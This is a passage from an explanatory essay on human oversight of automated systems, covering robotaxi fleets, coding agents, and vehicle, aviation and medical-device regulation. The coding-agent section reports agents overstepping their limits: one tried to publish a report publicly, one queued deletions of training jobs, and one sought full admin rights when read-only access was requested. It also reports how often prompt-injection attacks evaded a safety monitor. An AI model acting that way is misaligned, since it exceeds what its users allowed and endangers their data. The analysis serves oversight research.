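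The same two-person rule would work badly for stopping the pump. If each clinician is independently available 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time, whereas at least one is available 99% of the time. A risky action should therefore require two people, but either of them should be able to stop it, provided that stopping leads to a safe state. This makes unnecessary stops more common, but they are usually less harmful than being unable to stop the pump when necessary.

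The second person needs actual power, because someone who can only comment is a weak safeguard in the last 30 seconds before a collision. On the Tupolev, the copilot twice questioned the descent, but he had no official role on that flight and, as the BFU found, could not get anyone to listen.

Recording overrides can deter misuse and helps designers find out how often people are right when they disagree with the machine, which the off-switch game represents by ε. It does nothing to prevent the first bad override. The log has to show the information each side had as well as what it did. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended recording background conversation at controllers' workstations and storing enough data to reconstruct exactly what their screens had displayed. A record of button presses alone would make a reasonable decision based on a bad display look like carelessness. Neither the machine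 nor the person overriding it should be able to alter the log.

A machine shouldn't be able to override its own stop function. The 737 MAX's cutout switches disconnected the motor, so MCAS could not reverse them by issuing another command. A "stop" button that only sends a request to the main program offers much less protection, because the fault may be in that program. The stop also shouldn't expire by itself. If a wearer suspends an insulin pump's automatic dosing, the program may sound a reminder after an hour, but it shouldn't resume dosing just because its own readings look normal.

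People also need to know when a protective function has stopped working. At Überlingen, maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on the controller's screen, and the screen did not show that it was off. The BFU recommended that the system display such a failure at the workstation. The same would be sensible for a stop button, because people rarely press it and might not notice that it had failed until they needed it.

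## When there are too few people to review what systems do

A stop button does not help if everyone who could press it is busy. Most of the earlier examples had one person for each machine, but a company that runs thousands of systems wants a small team to supervise them all. How small that team can be depends on how often the systems need help and how long each request takes to handle.

### How many operators a fleet needs

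If N systems each send r requests an hour, and an operator needs s hours to handle each one, the average number of busy operators is:

N·r·s

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute. The operators receive 500 requests an hour, so about 8 of them are busy on average. If an event then makes each car ask for help every ten minutes, 6,000 requests arrive each hour and the company needs 100 operators.

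Even on an ordinary day, eight operators would be too few, because requests come in bunches. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary around one minute, a car would wait more than a minute on average with nine operators and about three seconds with twelve. Twelve is therefore ample, as long as the cars' problems are unrelated.

During the event, twelve operators can handle 12 requests a minute, but the 1,000 cars initially send 100. Even if the operators made no mistakes, more than 800 cars would be waiting within the first half hour. Because a waiting car doesn't ask again, the queue would eventually stop growing at about 870 cars, each waiting more than an hour.

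A human fallback is therefore weakest when many systems fail together, just as a backup controller fails if it shares a battery with the main one. The company could keep 100 people on every shift, but on most days about 90 of them would have nothing to do. It could instead plan to reduce one of the three numbers in an emergency by taking cars off the road (N), letting them handle more situations without an operator (r), or having an operator answer a question once for all the cars that send it (s).

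### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it should proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

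The city's side of the story comes mainly from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, the fire department and the emergency management department. The two accounts together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
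| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew. One is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
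| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports about the cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 retrievals. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

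The city's dispatchers also had to wait on Waymo's emergency hotline. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, because 911 calls were about 40% above average that day and calls to the fire department were 58% above. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four.

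### What part the confirmation requests played

Waymo says the backlog left some cars standing at dark intersections. But it also says some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and it hasn't published a breakdown. The surge Waymo describes doesn't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours earlier. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

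A rough calculation suggests that the number of operators wasn't the whole problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken an agent one minute, the work would have occupied about 11 people from noon to 11 p.m., or 58 if it had all come within two hours. Seventy agents could have handled either workload, if Waymo had that many on duty in December and they had nothing else to do.

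The agents had other work to do, since they covered every city where Waymo operated. Waymo sends each request only to an agent certified for that type, so some may not have been allowed to answer. Requests may have taken longer than usual to handle in the chaos, or a car may have sent several from one intersection.

Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo said that an answer takes seconds on average and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies. It did not say how often the cars send requests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Markey questioned gave that figure. At a city hearing in March, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars. Without r and the number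 of operators, outsiders can't check whether a company has enough people.

Philip Koopman, who criticised Cruise's fallback after its 2023 crash, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He seems mostly right. Each car acted defensibly by stopping and asking for help, and the harm came from hundreds of cars following the same rule in one part of the city. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Operators who answer requests in order of arrival may then spend time on a car that can't move until they have dealt with the one in front.

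### What Waymo and the state changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests, a system for prioritising problems, and more training for its emergency hotline staff.

The first of these changes gives the cars more autonomy. Waymo said it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. How much safety is lost by asking agents less often depends on how often they stopped a car from doing something dangerous, such as pulling out in front of a lorry. Waymo must have the records to work this out, but it hasn't published them.

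Waymo also told Markey that requests per mile are falling and that staffing will change accordingly. This is efficient on ordinary days, but it could make emergencies worse. If the cars in the earlier example improved until each needed help only once every four hours, the average number of operators needed would fall from 8 to 4, but an event that made every car need help every ten minutes would still require 100.

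California adopted rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can electronically order cars out of an area, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

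Three days later, several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes after a fireworks show, and some reportedly ran out of battery. City officials said in CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* that tow trucks took hours to get through the same traffic. Answering calls quickly doesn't help much when crews can't reach the car. Waymo kept growing despite these problems, and in August it announced that the state had approved a larger service area, as Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reported.

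In November, Waymo tried reducing N in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that it suspended its Bay Area service before storms arrived, after several of its taxis had stalled in heavy rain the week before. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on a forecast, and earthquakes can't be forecast. SFMTA wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with local agencies.

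### Software agents and approval fatigue

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking many actions in a row, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Suppose a developer runs four coding agents at once. Each takes 60 actions an hour, and checking an action properly takes 30 seconds. Checking all 240 actions would take the developer two hours for every hour the agents run.

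When a robotaxi company has too few operators, everyone can see the cars standing in the street. The shortage is harder to see when a developer reviews a coding agent's actions, because the developer can approve them without reading and usually nothing goes wrong. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This doesn't prove that they approve without reading, since most of the requests are probably harmless. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, so they seem to look harder at larger and rarer decisions.

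Anthropic also ran a more direct test, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

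The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer and may have been less careful. Still, their review was a very weak safeguard. It caught about one dangerous command in seven (d = 0.136 in the review inequality), and only one in twenty when the reviewer was tired.

### Alternatives to approving everything

A developer could be asked to approve only actions that are consequential or hard to undo, such as deleting a database or publishing a file. The developer would then get fewer requests, and each would be more likely to deserve attention. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes leaving routine coding to automated checks but personally reviewing work that affects other teams.

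The weakness of this approach is that someone has to sort the actions first, and the same action can be harmless or serious depending on the context. Sending code to a private repository is routine, while sending it to a public one may leak a company's secrets. Harm can also build up from many small steps, none of which would seem worth reviewing on its own.

Limits on an agent's permissions work even when no one is watching. In a sandbox, an isolated environment, the agent can reach only certain files and networks, so it can't delete other files. Someone still has to set the limits correctly in advance. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

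People also loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for permission. Most of those rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An organisation that relies on such limits should therefore check what they have become after a few months of use, and decide who may change them.

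The remaining option is an automated monitor that checks every action and involves a person only when necessary. Anthropic's version, auto mode, uses a classifier to block actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

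Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it would have allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%). This comparison covers only dangerous commands, because Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless ones in the test.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic, which sells the product, benefits if people believe they can safely leave it running.

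The monitor can also fail when someone is trying to get past it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, testers hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but hardly any succeeded without it either, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to the attacks.

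The return to manual approval is the weakest part of the design. It happens after the monitor has repeatedly flagged the agent's actions as dangerous, often late in a long session, when the person asked to decide may refuse only one dangerous command in twenty. It would be safer for the agent to stop and explain the problem, since people seem to scrutinise plans more than individual commands. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems, but it made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps.

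### How far an agent can get before anyone notices

A person taking over from an agent also has limited time to do so, but may not know that the time has started to run. If an agent acts every ten seconds and its user checks on it every half hour, the agent can take 180 actions before anyone sees the first. The delay is harmless if the user can undo all of them, but some actions cause damage immediately.

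Anthropic describes three incidents with its own agents in 2026 in which waiting for a person to notice would probably have been too slow. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to put it on a public website. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A user asked a third to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to get full administrative control.

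In each case, the monitor intervened before the action took effect, so the incidents don't show how long a person would have taken to notice. Anthropic also presumably chose examples that make its product look good. Still, a person would have had little time to act, since strangers can copy a public report within minutes, and logging a deletion doesn't bring the data back. A person or a program therefore has to check such actions before they happen.

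### Whether people can oversee agents in advance

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act's oversight rules, including Article 14, fit agents poorly because agents are meant to operate largely without people. More generally, they think the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a well-defined role. An agent that can pick up new tools and tasks fits none of these assumptions well. They also point out that many agents aren't high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them.

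Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that reacting to an agent's behaviour has limits. Checking every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while looking for patterns afterwards can reveal harm too late. They propose doing more of the oversight in advance.

Their main example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dealing with dozens of messages an hour. Before it starts, she sets rules, values and conditions under which it must consult her. She might forbid it to mention unpublished results and have it pass on every message from a journalist. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and why, and revises her instructions. Managers delegate to employees in much the same way, but employees also learn a lot from colleagues and can ask what the boss would want. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent can't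 be relied on to learn this way, so she has to make her expectations explicit.

She may forget a rule, the system may translate one badly, the agent may not follow it, or she may miss the breach when she inspects the records. If the agent handles 40 messages an hour for eight hours, checking each for 30 seconds would take her two hours and forty minutes a day. Checking a random tenth of them would take only 16 minutes, but she would have a 90% chance of missing any particular mistake.

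Baum and colleagues think their approach is arguably compatible with Article 14, because they count instructing the agent and inspecting its work as parts of its operation. This argument is less convincing for actions that nobody can undo. But they don't claim that oversight in advance can replace intervention while the agent is acting, and the agent's instructions are supposed to specify when it must call for help.

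When an agent refers a message to a person, somebody has to be free to deal with it. If a hospital runs 500 such agents, and each refers one message an hour that takes three minutes to deal with, 25 people will be busy answering them. If a wave of fraudulent emails makes every agent refer ten messages an hour, the hospital will need 250 people.

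## How cars, aircraft and medical devices are given limits on autonomy

The size of a control room matters only if systems are allowed to run without a person at each one. The 2019 guidelines don't specify when that is acceptable, so the regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices have had to decide for themselves, and they limit different things.

### Who acts as the fallback in a car

Carmakers describe automation with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its standard J3016 has six levels, which differ mainly in who drives and who must act when the system can't continue:

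| Level | Who drives | Who acts as the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The driver, with at most some help | The driver |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road | The driver, at once and possibly without warning |
| 3 | The system, within its operational domain | The user, after a request to take over |
| 4 | The system, within its operational domain | The system |
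| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

The operational domain is the conditions, such as place, speed and weather, in which the developer intends the system to work. Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157, with its ten-second transition demand, is Level 3, while Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

A higher level isn't necessarily more dangerous. Level 3 relies on a person to take over, and that person may have been watching a film. Level 4 removes this reliance because the system has to reach a safe state by itself, but it also removes someone who might have noticed what the system missed. The levels also don't specify speed or surroundings. A slow shuttle in a car park and a robotaxi in San Francisco traffic can both be Level 4, so a regulator can't set a sensible limit from the level alone.

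### EU approval of driverless vehicles

The EU starts by limiting where and for what purpose a vehicle may drive itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows approval for three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a fixed route between two points, and valet parking, in which the car parks itself. The manufacturer then sets the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, including the weather, light and type of road. The vehicle must recognise these conditions and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of the domain.

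A remote operator may help such a vehicle but not drive it. The operator can tell it to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator can also ask it to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. The system does the driving throughout, so a manufacturer can't use a remote driver as the fallback.

The regulation forbids "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

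That target is very hard to prove by driving. At an average of 30 km/h, it amounts to one death in 300 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle does better, a manufacturer would have to drive it for about 30 million hours, or 900 million kilometres, without a death. No manufacturer can do that before a vehicle goes on sale, so the approval authority instead assesses the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management, checks whether its simulations are credible and tests the vehicle in selected traffic situations. After approval, the manufacturer has to report how the vehicle performs on the road.

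Some of the traffic situations come with exact limits. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than:

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed between the two vehicles, β is the assumed maximum braking, ρ is the time the system takes to start braking, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, the regulation uses a much lower β in this situation, and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

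This answer is more precise than anything in Article 15 of the AI Act because it separates the collisions a system must prevent from those it may fail to prevent. The rules on pedestrians make the same distinction. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. If an obstacle hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, and a person hit at 40 km/h can still die.

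The rule for after a crash is weaker. The vehicle must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator have confirmed that it is safe. Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco stopped, then dragged the pedestrian while performing this kind of manoeuvre. The crash rule doesn't require the vehicle to stay where it is, so a manufacturer would have to infer the need to stay put from the regulation's general duty to protect human life.

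Even after approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life, and member states still decide whether and how driverless vehicles may operate on their roads.

The exemptions that let these vehicles onto the EU market also limit each manufacturer to registering 1,500 of one type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that cap, starting with valet parking. It limits speed to 30 km/h and makes the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, even if a car park operator runs the service. The requirements for unlimited registration are stricter. A parking car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel, with no exception for those that appear too late.

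The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect, and the tests then use an object of that size. This leaves a gap, because a manufacturer could pick a size larger than a toddler. The approval authority should refuse such a choice, since it sets the pass and fail criteria and the 2022 text asks for special attention to children and prams, but it would have been simpler for the text to state the size.

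### The UN rules in late 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the EU. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model for national rules and also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

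Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent out the formal notice on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted six months after that, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

Under the global regulation on automated driving systems, a system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, data recorders and continuous monitoring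 after sale.

That driver is hypothetical, so someone has to define how they would behave. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers explain how they arrived at the standard and applied it. They might model a reference driver's reactions or list the behaviour expected of a careful driver. Both methods are defensible, but two manufacturers could pass the same test using quite different definitions of the driver.

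Work on the next version has already begun, and the papers that GlobalAutoRegs lists from October 2026 show where the first one is thin:

- Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the system to hand over control gradually, and to take it back if the user is driving unsafely. This would help the driver who responds to a transition demand quickly but does the wrong thing.
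- The UK suggests considering requirements for what a vehicle does when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars waited for delayed answers in just this way.
- Japan wants to examine systems in which one AI model does everything from seeing the road to choosing a manoeuvre, because investigators may be unable to reproduce or explain a failure.

The motoring federation FIA seems right to describe the rules, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

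### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Robotaxis in the United States now provide the best evidence on whether Level 4 driving is safe. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

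| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If the benchmark is right, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end. Deaths are even rarer, and the record is too short to judge them against the EU's indicative target. At 30 km/h, 271 million miles is about 15 million hours, half of what a manufacturer would need to show that it met the target, even if nobody had died.

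The human benchmark is less certain than Waymo's own injury rate. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Part of the benchmark's range comes from an adjustment for the streets where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

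An outside study also found fewer crashes, though the effect was smaller. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would typically report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*.

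The crash counts are small here too. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that IIHS started with 736 crashes, judged 22% likely to be police-reportable, and counted 64 in autonomous mode. If the main result rests on those 64, the margin of error runs from about 59% to 75% fewer crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was very small.

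The two analyses differ most on San Francisco. Waymo's figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes there (90%), whereas IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. The analyses cover different years and count different crashes, so both can be correct. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

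Another objection, in the headline of that article, is that human drivers are too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, while the UN standard is a competent and careful driver. If such a driver had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than that driver's, so its cars would probably pass a stricter test too, at least on the roads where they have driven. However, the benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that analysts consider it a constraint that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

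The crash rates in the table also leave out some kinds of harm, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late because a robotaxi is in the way. And the figures cover cars together with the remote staff who assist them, so they don't show how safe the cars would be without that help. IIHS itself warned that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement, which matters more as fleets grow.

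### What aviation lets a learned component do

Aviation regulators limit the human role and the severity of a possible failure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, sets out three levels of AI in its concept paper on machine learning:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Provides information or supports a decision | Decides and carries out every action |
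| 2, human-AI teaming | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 3, advanced automation | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors remotely (3A) or isn't involved (3B) |

At Levels 1 and 2, the only levels for which EASA has written guidance, the pilot or air traffic controller remains accountable for the operation. EASA says Level 3 will need separate thought about who is accountable once the system has authority, so the open question in aviation is partly legal.

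The paper also adapts the whole ALTAI questionnaire to aviation. Answers to the original had no consequences, but EASA combines its version with a safety assessment that an applicant can fail.

Learned components have trouble passing that assessment. A failure that could destroy a large aircraft must be expected no more than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The EU's indicative target for driverless vehicles allows a rate 100 times higher, but it counts deaths from any cause, while the aircraft limit applies to one type of failure that could kill hundreds of people.

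Suppose a neural network guides a landing by analysing ten camera images a second, and any wrong answer would crash the aircraft. It processes 36,000 images an hour, so to meet the target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, it could misread at most about one image in 36 trillion, an error rate too low for anyone to verify by testing. A real design would tolerate isolated errors, but a neural network's errors tend to come in runs because consecutive images share the same conditions, such as fog.

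Engineers can't show by testing alone that ordinary aircraft software has a failure rate as low as one in a billion, so they assign each component an assurance level from A to E, according to how bad its failure could be. At the higher levels, they trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. This tracing doesn't work for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can identify which of them implement a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain".

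Under EASA's proposed replacement, "learning assurance", the developer has to show that the training data are correct, complete and representative of the operational domain, and that the trained model performs adequately on data it hasn't seen. If the developer can't explain the model well enough, the remaining risk has to be mitigated separately.

EASA does not yet trust this method for the most dangerous functions. It will initially reject applications in which a component trained on labelled examples needs assurance level A or B, the levels for failures that could be catastrophic or nearly so. Components trained on unlabelled data can't go above level D. Developers often meet a strict target by combining redundant parts, each built to a lower level, but EASA does not allow this for parts inside the AI component. EASA plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

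Aviation restricts systems that engineers cannot verify, rather than autonomy itself. Conventional autopilots have landed airliners in fog since the 1960s, and engineers can check every rule they follow. An autonomous system made of simple, proven parts can therefore be easier to certify than a sophisticated assistant that engineers cannot verify.

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, so a fully autonomous learned system has no route to routine approval yet. It turns much of the concept paper into draft specifications. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these specifications to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

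### Diagnostic devices that advise and devices that decide

A medical device's manufacturer declares its intended purpose, which limits the task and the type of patient. An independent notified body then checks the evidence for most AI devices before they go on sale in the EU. How strict the check is depends on the device's class under the Medical Device Regulation.

The classes handle diagnosis and treatment differently. Rule 11 classifies diagnostic software by how much harm a wrong decision based on it could do, whether or not a doctor reviews its output. A program that issues diagnoses on its own can therefore be in the same class as one that only advises. Rule 22 puts closed-loop devices, which measure a patient and act on the result, in the highest class. The insulin pump from the earlier examples faces the strictest checks because it acts by itself.

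Most AI for chest X-rays marks suspicious areas for a radiologist, who decides what they mean and writes the report. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received EU certification in 2022 to issue some reports without a radiologist. It does this only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reports the rest.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists had found 1,100 of them abnormal. The software correctly held back 1,090 of these (99.1%) and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports identified 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones, although many of the missed abnormalities were minor.

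Because of this caution, ChestLink recognised only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have saved radiologists about 8% of their work. It would have issued 130 reports alone, and ten of those patients had an abnormality. That is one wrong report in 13, despite a sensitivity of 99%, because most of the patients in this study were ill. If 90% of X-rays were normal, as they might be in a screening programme, the same error rates would give about one wrong report in 280. The intended purpose therefore has to specify the patients as well as the task.

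IDx-DR, an eye test used in the United States, goes further because it reports both good and bad results without a doctor. It checks photographs taken at an ordinary clinic for diabetic eye disease. It recommends a specialist for patients with more than mild disease and a repeat test in a year for the rest. In the trial that led to its authorisation in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 819 patients. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without. The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%.

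Regulators accepted an autonomous device that misses about one case in eight. That is defensible because the disease usually progresses slowly, the patient returns in a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise get no eye examination at all. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in an aircraft's landing system. The company also agreed to take on liability for the device's diagnoses, so a clinic isn't liable for a result that nobody there is qualified to check.

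### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for reducing human review in medicine comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden that included almost 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. All the radiologists could see the software's score and marks.

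Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the group without AI (61,248 compared with 109,692). Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000). The false alarm rate was only slightly higher with AI, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next and include those that the first screening missed. It was chosen over the number of cancers detected because some detected cancers might never have caused harm. In January, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening could have produced anything from 35% fewer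 interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial narrowly met its target. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The MASAI trial is far better evidence than the small experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Automation bias may well have affected some readings, but screening with AI did at least as well overall as screening without it, with little more than half the readings. The trial used one AI system in one country with experienced radiologists, and it can't show whether fewer women will die. It also doesn't support removing radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram.

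### What widens autonomy in practice

| | Driverless vehicles in the EU | Learned components in aircraft | Diagnostic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
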